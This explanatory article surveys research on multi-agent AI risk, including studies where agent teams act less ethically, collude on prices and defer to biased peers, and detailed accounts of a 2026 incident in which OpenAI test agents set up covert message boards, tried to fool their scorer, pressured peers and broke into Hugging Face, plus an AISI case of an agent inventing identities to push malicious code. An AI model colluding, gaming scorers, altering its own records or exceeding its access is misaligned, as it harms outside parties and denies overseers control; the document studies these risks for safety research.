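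The news recommender had to attract as many views as possible, and the researchers had given false stories more views on average. Agents working alone usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but teams almost always left the safeguards out.

In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had built a more balanced system itself, but it approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict, so its review only appeared to provide oversight.

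Shen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the difference. Single agents refused tasks more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but leaving out all refusals reduced the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks by only about a fifth, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. A language model had graded the proposals, but human reviewers also rated those from teams as less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

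The researchers also tried to make the comparison fair to the single agent. In the consultancy tasks, it received a list of the team's roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion between them. In the software tasks, it got extra iterations because it had more to do. This partly answers the objection that the team and the single agent had different instructions, although each team member still worked from a narrower assignment.

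The ethics gap between single agents and teams varied by model and task. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Opus 4.1, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap of 0.14 did not shrink. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following basic team instructions, such as sending e-mails in the right format.

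The teams' commercial advantage nearly disappeared where the ethics gap did, falling from 0.55 to 0.06 in the consultancy tasks. Much of the teams' extra effectiveness may therefore have come from doing profitable things that the single agent had declined to do. If so, the study is good evidence that dividing work can change what agents are willing to do, but weaker evidence that teams have better ideas.

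### Keeping prices up

One of Anthropic's experiments, a Bertrand pricing game, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four sources. In this game, sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all sellers have the same costs, each can gain by slightly undercutting the others, which normally pushes the price down towards cost. No seller can keep the price high alone, because the others would take its customers.

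Anthropic put between three and eight agents in such a game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

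The agents colluded explicitly when they could exchange messages, but they could also collude using only public prices, perhaps because copies of one model tend to reason alike about the same situation. A regulator who read every message between the agents could therefore still miss the collusion.

Acting alike does not always help the agents. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. The agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once, which greatly reduced their rewards.

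### When a team does worse than its best member

Groups of agents often perform badly, which limits these abilities. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) from Stanford, Emory and Apple tested teams of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. The agents had no assigned roles, so they had to work out for themselves whom to listen to.

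In one task, the agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent had NASA's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking had 79% more error than that agent's own, and 82% more when the team was told who the expert was. The other agents tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that compromised more did worse. Teams also did worse relative to the expert as they grew from two to eight members.

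The study is best known for its finding that teams fell 6% to 41% short of their best member on standard question sets. This needs some care, because the "best member" is a different agent for each question, namely one that happened to answer it correctly. No real agent can match that. The same study also gives the score of the best single model:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Best single model | Team | Team told who is strongest on each question | At least one member correct |
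|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Each set had only 100 questions, so differences of one or two points mean little. The ordinary teams did about as well as the best single model on four of the five sets and clearly worse on mathematics. Teams given a hint about which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four sets, but such a hint would not normally be available. Pappu and colleagues show convincingly that teams waste expertise when one member has all of it, at least with the small, older models used in the ranking tasks. Their results on the question sets mainly show that teams rarely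 gain anything from having several members.

When one member was told to sabotage the ranking, the team's performance hardly suffered, possibly because the habit of compromising diluted the saboteur's contribution too. But the same habit may make a team less safe by diluting a warning from the only member that notices a problem. In the consultancy teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents went further and left colleagues who had raised ethical concerns out of later e-mails.

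Groups can also make poor use of what their members know, as Anthropic found when it tested groups of four in which only individual members knew the decisive facts. If all four voted by coin toss, the right option would get a majority 31% of the time, and groups of most models scored only slightly above that or below it. But groups of Mythos 5 agents usually chose correctly, so a firm should not count on poor teamwork to stop agents from combining information that is spread among them.

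Results in programming are similar. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 abandoned much of their code because it conflicted with other agents' code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only the newest model, Sonnet 5, shared files and still got most of its changes accepted, but the games were bad with every model.

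Whether a team helps depends a lot on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that teams tend to help when the parts of a task can be done separately, and to do harm when each step depends closely on the last. The Daily Star's *AI agent performance* reports a study in which teams improved financial analysis by over 80% but did 70% worse than a single agent at step-by-step planning in a game. These results fit the arithmetic of the three-step task, where agents gain by searching separately and combining short findings. Much of that gain would disappear if every finding took a long discussion to explain.

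### Which comparisons a claim of emergence needs

A team usually produces more text than a single agent, so it may do better simply because it has had more attempts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled for this by giving single agents and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. On questions that required combining several facts, the single agent matched or beat the best team, within statistical error, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

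Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's members write on the basis of C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something relevant to the answer, but it can't add anything that was not in C. An agent that made perfect use of C could therefore never do worse than agents that see only the messages. Real models use long or cluttered texts imperfectly, so a team that divides the reading may catch up.

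The argument assumes that the single agent may read all of C. In the example firm, no agent may. H cannot open R's files, so a group that exchanges messages can know things that H could not learn alone with any number of tokens. Equal tokens are thus the right comparison for a claim about skill, but a claim about access also has to take permissions into account. Three control runs, all with the same models, would separate the possible explanations:

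| Control run | If it produces the same result |
|---|---|
| Each agent alone, with its own permissions and instructions | One agent would have done it anyway |
| The same agents without messages, using the same total tokens | More attempts explain the result |
| One agent with everyone's permissions and the same total tokens | Pooled permissions are enough to explain it |

Suppose the example firm's agents leak a personnel record when they work together, but not when they work separately or as a group that can't exchange messages. If one agent with all three sets of permissions also leaks the record, the messages have let the group get around the firm's separation of permissions. The leak is emergent in the narrow sense that no member would have caused it alone, but a more privileged agent would have done the same thing. If the privileged agent refuses, dividing the work has changed what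 the agents were willing to do. This would be stronger evidence of emergence, and it would call for a different remedy, because the agents would have needed more context rather than fewer permissions.

Shen and colleagues come closest to this last comparison. They gave one agent the whole assignment and found that it often refused or behaved better. They also gave it extra iterations, which doesn't guarantee that it used as many tokens as the group, but a shortage of tokens is unlikely to explain why an agent recognised predatory lending. For the flaw search, Anthropic reports the tokens, but to show that communication made the difference, it would also have to let 45 agents search wherever they liked without a forum.

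## What happened when isolated agents found each other in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its internal systems. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and meant every agent to work in isolation. But some agents discovered they could leave each other messages, and the attack grew out of the projects they organised through those messages.

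Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A scientist from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second account. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so each account is a check on the other, but only a partial one, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and drew on METR's findings.

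### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Under its instructions, any other route counts as failure. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw. They did not intend this, but it is hard to know in advance whether a flaw is usable.

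OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This is lower than the creators' estimate, perhaps because models found some of the flags by other routes. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests and let some agents run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though not in this configuration.

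The warnings began in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared store of software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7.

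Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise at the time how significant the messages were.

### How the board grew

By the afternoon of July 8, about a day after the tests restarted, agents were exchanging messages again. Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up what became the main board and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files.

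The minimal permissions for installing software also let the agents write to the store, so they needed no special access to do this. OpenAI had put the agents on separate machines but connected all of them to this one service.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most about 6% used the board and at most about 3.5% took part in the attack.

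Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't think this was enough, because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags. Their belief was reasonable, since it came from their instructions and the published paper on ExploitGym. But their main projects over the next few days, and eventually much of the attack, were based on this mistaken belief.

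### The coordinator and its recruiters

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget (the amount of work it could do before it had to stop). The founder gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent became an important coordinator and set out to find a general way of fooling the scorer.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Nobody had given it authority over the other agents, and it probably owed its position to its large budget and the founder's notes.

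The agents also developed rules for working together. They could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent that wanted to take over an absent agent's job announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. In another, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes and took the silence as consent.

Any agent could post under any name, and on July 13 one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent apparently acted on a signature without checking it. A signature can show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent has any right to give orders.

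Some of the coordinator's plans required agents to risk failing their own tasks, so it assigned some long-running agents to recruit others whose budgets had almost run out. One plan was to learn how the scorer worked. An agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scoring, but it could arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board after it stopped. This did not help the agent and could spoil its submission. Many attempts failed, but on July 11 one volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

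Recruiters sometimes pressed other agents hard. One agent had promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, so that the group could see whether an easier version would replace it. When it tried to delay by two hours, a recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the flag and the scorer would fail it anyway. The recruiter added that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness meant going ahead. It apparently did, though METR could not confirm this.

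Another agent tried to make its own machine reset and never reported back. The others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned against repeating the test. The agent that had first proposed the scoring tests had prepared a more ambitious one for its own task, but removed it minutes before finishing because it decided that the risk to its submission outweighed what the group would learn.

Many of the volunteers thought they had already lost, so they believed they were giving up little. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of self-sacrifice than the recruiters' language suggests. At least one volunteer still had a very large budget. It hesitated, then agreed when others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were probably near zero.

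### From the board to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On July 9 the founder noticed a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records and asked the board whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed online and posted them. Early on July 11 the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of other agents left their projects to join in.

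That afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on the servers. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters less than 13 hours later. In total, they ran code on 41 of the systems that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

METR counts about 700 agents that took part in the attack at some point. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it started, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have participated only briefly.

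Early on July 12, many agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. OpenAI did not find evidence linking the attack to its own agents until July 20.

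### What the agents achieved together

METR believes the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is clearest for the scoring tests, because a lone agent would have stopped running before it could use the result. METR says it can't tell without more experiments how difficult other achievements were, such as building easier versions of the programs the agents were supposed to attack. Some of the coordination may have been a distraction. METR never saw the agents achieve their main goal, a general way to fool the scorer.

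It is less clear how much the break-in itself depended on the group. One agent found the credentials and worked out how to extract data. In May, another agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file, so at least some agents would take such steps for their own tasks.

The board let hundreds of agents use each discovery within hours, and several of those agents made further discoveries. This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic of shared discoveries. But nobody ran the same agents without a board, so we don't know whether one agent working alone would have got as far with more time.

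### Why the agents said they joined

METR used a model to label the motives of 100 agents based on their reasoning. These agents had joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents joined. Most had several motives.

| Motive that the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
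| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions. METR concludes that learning about the scorer mattered more. That was the primary motive for about 60 of the 100 agents, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, though METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The difference matters because a way to fool the scorer would help every agent on the board, while a stolen solution helps only agents with the same task.

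Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR describes one agent that declined to take part because it concluded that another agent's activity was malicious. It had noticed that the other agent seemed to control a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets. Around 50 of the 533 agents did not quickly join, but METR does not say how many refused and how many were busy with something else.

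Other agents set narrower limits. One would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. Another considered e-mailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and asked on the board for consent or a veto. A different agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that proposed it complied. So the agents could restrain each other as well as urge each other on, as Doug and Mira did in the *Agents of Chaos* study. But such restraint was rare, and the agents that debated the e-mail were already using a computer they had broken into.

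No agent that METR studied tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it, but decided it was not their task or saw no way to do it. Some agents reported problems to the board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

### How reliable the findings are

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that when deciding on the text, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

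METR estimated that the agents whose records it received were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. There were about 1,300 of these records, most of them extremely long, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do most of the reading.

METR found these analysts unreliable. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to say plainly that an agent had submitted malicious code under a false description. METR noticed no deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have noticed any. Such errors could make the agents look more reasonable or better organised than they were. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the table of motives, which METR did not check in detail. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also altered small parts of the records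 of their own actions, and METR can't rule out subtler changes.

The results may not apply to agents in ordinary use. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of over 100. However, OpenAI is assessing its own safeguards, and it does not report how agents with those safeguards behave after finding hundreds of other agents already at work.

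OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. That may be true of the attack, but it fits the agents' messaging less well. They had been improvising message boards since May, and when OpenAI erased one, they built a new one two days later.

### A second case, with another company's model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own, smaller incident in late July and disclosed it in August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

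In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. Another incident involved an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

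In its summary, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes Anthropic agents coordinating while they pressured the maintainer. The pressure seems to have been less collective than that description suggests, since AISI mentions no coordinator or recruiters and most of the unsanctioned activity came from one agent.

Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made them believe the task had no permitted solution, much like the OpenAI agents given impossible tasks. Others took unsanctioned action even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge, so an impossible task may encourage this behaviour but isn't required for it. AISI is unsure when the main agent understood that its actions were real and how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

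### Training, peer influence or selection?

OpenAI attributes the messaging largely to training. It trains its models to start sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool, and it believes this habit generalised to unofficial channels. A review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A researcher told METR that some models learn to collaborate with other agents, which could explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions.

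The difference between the two models fits this explanation. About 10% of the agents on the board ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 5% of those in the attack did. By a rough calculation, 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 60% of those running on the research model, which OpenAI had trained for collaboration. But other factors could also explain the gap. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence too, and the Sol agents may have run at different times or with smaller budgets. Other misbehaviour, such as probing the surrounding systems, also increased during the training run that OpenAI reviewed. Collaboration training is therefore a plausible cause of the messaging, but it is much less clear that it helped cause the attack.

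A second explanation is that agents joined because their peers did. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed how to extract data from Hugging Face, and some agents mentioned their peers as a reason. But the posts that could have prompted conformity also told every agent about a promising new source of information. Copies of one model might all have reacted to this news in the same way without being influenced by each other's behavior.

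Selection must explain at least some of the 90%. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and nearly all the tasks they discussed there were ones no model had solved. The 533 agents had then spent at least four hours on a board where cheating was the main topic. A randomly chosen agent with a solvable task might have been much less likely to join. OpenAI's training may also have contributed, because it sometimes rewarded agents that had cheated or exploited the systems around them. But selection does not explain why agents helped each other so much, often with no benefit to their own tasks.

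The three explanations are compatible, and probably each is partly right. Three experiments would help to separate them:

| Comparison, with everything else equal | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Models trained with and without the collaboration tool | **Training:** only the models trained with the tool regularly build or use message boards |
| A board that reports only the technical discovery, and one that also shows peers joining | **Peer influence:** more agents join when they can see that others have |
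| Agents placed on the board at random, and agents that found it themselves | **Selection:** agents placed there at random join much less often |

The data METR analysed can't replace these experiments, because it includes only agents that used the board. OpenAI could run a weaker test with its own records. Several agents often had the same task, so OpenAI could compare those that found the board with those that didn't, though the agents that found it were probably already searching harder.

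OpenAI has withdrawn the research model, even from its own researchers, and would have to reactivate it to run the experiments on it. Outside researchers could test peer influence and selection with GPT-5.6 Sol. But if Sol agents rarely joined, we would learn little about the research model, whose agents made up about 95% of the attackers.

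## If every agent passes its safety tests, is the group safe?

Testing a group of agents is harder than testing one, so a firm would like to test its agents separately and then connect them. Separate testing is enough only if safety composes, meaning that a system is safe whenever each of its parts is safe.

The group can be unsafe even if every agent passes. Suppose the example firm tests each agent alone to see whether it can send a personnel record to an outsider. The records agent R passes because it can't send mail outside the firm. The mail agent M passes because it has no records to send, and the help-desk agent H passes because it has neither records nor outside mail. Once the firm connects them, R can put a record in a reply, and M can then mail that record to an outsider.

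More demanding tests of each agent would help somewhat. The firm could send R improper requests to see whether it refuses, and give M letters that contain personnel data to see whether it holds them back. The underlying method is called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component guarantees something about its output as long as its input meets certain assumptions. If R guarantees that its replies contain no personnel data, and M is safe whenever it receives none, then the two are safe together.

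But tests of a language model can only support a statistical guarantee. If R keeps its guarantee in 99.9% of replies and writes 1,000 replies a day, M's assumption fails about once a day. M's designers also have to think of the right assumptions, and they may never have considered a letter that mentions a salary in passing.

### Older results from computer security

McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* that two systems that each keep secrets can leak them when connected. The standard he examined requires that an outsider who sees only a system's public output can learn nothing about the secret messages users send into it.

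In a simplified version of his example, systems A and B each send and receive secret messages, and each publicly announces whether its total so far, sent plus received, is odd or even. Each sends an unpredictable number, so an outsider who hears "odd" learns nothing about how many came in. The two are then connected so that they send secret messages only to each other, while A still receives some from users. If A and B exchange four messages and users send A three, A has handled seven and announces "odd", while B has handled four and announces "even". Both totals include the four messages exchanged, so an outsider can tell from the differing announcements that users sent an odd number.

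The unpredictable messages hid the users' messages only as long as nothing else counted the unpredictable ones. McCullough proposed a stricter standard, restrictiveness, which still holds when systems that meet it are connected. Whether safe agents form a safe group therefore depends on how one defines safety, and a definition that carries over to the group will usually rule out more systems.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an administrator can know in advance that a permission will never reach the wrong user. They described a system as a table of who has which rights to what, with commands that change the table, such as one that lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. They proved that no procedure can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can ever leak. The table and its commands can imitate any computer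 program so that the right leaks exactly if the program stops, and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

A computer can still check many restricted systems. If no command can create new users or files, the table has a finite number of possible states, and the computer can go through them all, though this may take impractically long. Checking is also possible if each command makes only one change to the table. For the Take-Grant model, which has a few fixed rules, Lipton and Snyder found a test in 1977 whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

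So a firm that fixes its agents and their permissions in advance is in a much better position than one whose agents can start new agents and give them rights. But these procedures only track rights, and H can learn what a file contains, by the reachability rule, without gaining the right to read it.

### Do the new proofs cover real agents?

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. The proof uses an example with only three capabilities, two of which are harmless alone but together produce the third, which is forbidden. Two agents with one harmless capability each can therefore reach the forbidden one together, though neither can alone. In the example firm, the harmless capabilities are reading personnel records and sending mail outside, and the forbidden one is sending a record to an outsider.

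The proof is correct but very simple, as Spera acknowledges. His procedure for checking a group is more useful. It lists the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, then checks whether the group's combined capabilities include any of them. Compiling the list can take impractically long for a large system, but the firm can reuse it for each new group as long as the rules for combining capabilities stay the same.

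The procedure is based only on what agents can do, not what they would do, so it would classify the example firm as unsafe even if R refused every improper request. It also implies that adding an agent can never make a group safer, but in the *Agents of Chaos* study, Doug's warning made Mira more careful. As with aggregation, someone has to know the dangerous combinations in advance.

Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which a model used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Such combinations are evidently common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

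Some of the paper's further claims are wrong, including Spera's argument that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns. In his own example, the first capability adds only itself, while the second adds itself and the forbidden one. The main result does not depend on this claim. Spera has a provisional patent on the method.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use a model closer to real agents, in which a language model repeatedly requests programs and reads their results. They imagine an agent that runs some program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes, and no general procedure can determine that for every program. By this argument, no general procedure can determine whether even a single agent is safe. They also argue that agents individually proven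 safe can be unsafe as a group.

Franco and Gershenson show that the question can be answered in principle when agents have limited time and memory, as real agents do. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known general method for such problems can take impractically long in the worst case. That difficulty applies to methods that must work for every possible agent. The example firm only needs to know about three, and it can make the task easier by giving them a few simple tools.

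### Will a group wait for human approval?

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. If the agent is unsure whether an action would help or harm, it has a reason to wait, because a sensible person will approve helpful actions and stop harmful ones.

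Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how much uncertainty this requires. Suppose the agent's beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how prone the person is to choosing badly. The agent then waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2. An agent that expects a benefit of 1 waits for approval, but one that expects a benefit of 3 goes ahead without it.

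An agent that would wait on its own may not wait when it interacts with another agent. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two nations whose AI agents both detect a threat to undersea cables. The table gives the first agent's payoffs, and the second agent's are the mirror image.

| First agent's choice | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
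| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the other agent is off, waiting is best, so each agent is corrigible alone. Waiting is also best if the other agent waits, but if the other acts, acting yields 3 and waiting only 2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both agents wait and one where both act. In each, neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if it has at least one stable outcome in which an agent prefers not to wait.

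This definition is strict because it doesn't depend on how likely the agents are to end up there. With these payoffs, an agent that expects the other either to act or to wait should wait if it thinks waiting is more than one-third likely. If the agents could exchange messages, both would prefer to agree on waiting, so communication might well make this group safer.

The payoffs are only illustrative, and the general proofs rest on different assumptions. The agents and the person all receive the same payoff. The agents choose simultaneously and know each other's beliefs. The person sees the true value of each option but sometimes chooses badly.

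Individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if the value of two actions taken together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues find several cases in which the group is not corrigible because the values do not add up this way. But if the person never chooses badly, waiting for their choice is always at least as good as the alternatives, regardless of how the actions combine. The failures in this model therefore depend on agents doubting the person's judgement.

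In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) work out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible.

Language models don't choose by calculating expected payoffs from bell curves, so none of this predicts how often real agents would skip approval. But it is a reason to test whether an agent that reliably asks for approval stops asking when it expects other agents to act without approval.

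### Collusion, conformity and deference

Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for group failures in 15 simulated settings, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026. Its full text, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gives these results for three of the failures:

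| Failure | Condition | Runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers collude on prices | Basic instructions | 1 of 5 |
| | Advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| | The same advice and a patient personality | 3 of 5 |
| A group accepts a false news story | Seven agents using popular sources, three careful checkers | 6 of 10 |
| A group follows a biased senior doctor | No mention of the doctor's experience | 0 of 10 |
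| | Description of the doctor as highly experienced | 10 of 10 |

In the collusion test, three sellers could exchange messages and set prices for ten rounds. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices tended to rise or stayed at least 50% above cost. Nobody suggested cooperation to the sellers, so the four positive runs support Anthropic's finding that agents can begin to collude without being asked. But each condition had only five runs, so chance could explain the difference between no collusive runs in one condition and three in another.

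In the news test, a summarising agent read reports from the other ten and decided whether the story was true. In a related experiment, a moderator chose between two remedies for a faulty phone. When the moderator initially favoured the correct remedy but most agents supported the wrong one, it chose the wrong one in all four runs. When it initially favoured the wrong remedy and most agents supported the correct one, it switched to the correct one in three of four runs. Following the majority therefore both caused and corrected errors, and a firm that trained its agents to resist majorities would lose some of these corrections.

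The strongest result concerns deference. Five agents worked on a patient's case in turn. One recommended the treatment that medical guidelines supported, and the next, playing a biased doctor, recommended a worse one. When Huang and colleagues told the last two agents that the doctor was highly experienced, the group chose the worse treatment in all ten runs, although the instructions also included a warning that authorities may be wrong. Chance can't plausibly explain the increase from zero failures without the claim about experience to ten with it. But the researchers call the failure deterministic, which is too strong, because a failure rate of 75% would still produce ten failures in ten runs about 6% of the time.

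The tests do not clearly show that these failures come from having a group. Huang and colleagues intended to keep the agents' instructions fixed and vary only how they interacted, but the comparisons for collusion and deference changed the instructions. None of the three tests included a single agent given all the same evidence. A lone agent might also have chosen the worse treatment if told that a highly experienced doctor recommended it.

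The conference abstract of *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* states that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks on their own. According to the full text, telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough. The medical group included an auditor that failed to stop the worse treatment, but its instructions only let it check allergies, absolute contraindications and doses, not question the choice of treatment.

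None of the three tests included a filter, a monitor or a model with better safety training, so they offer little evidence on whether such safeguards would work. In the medical test, leaving out the remark about the doctor's experience prevented every error.

### What developers test

AI companies report their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. In late August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation found only two examples of multi-agent testing in these documents. One, in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, is a set of basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The other is Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses.

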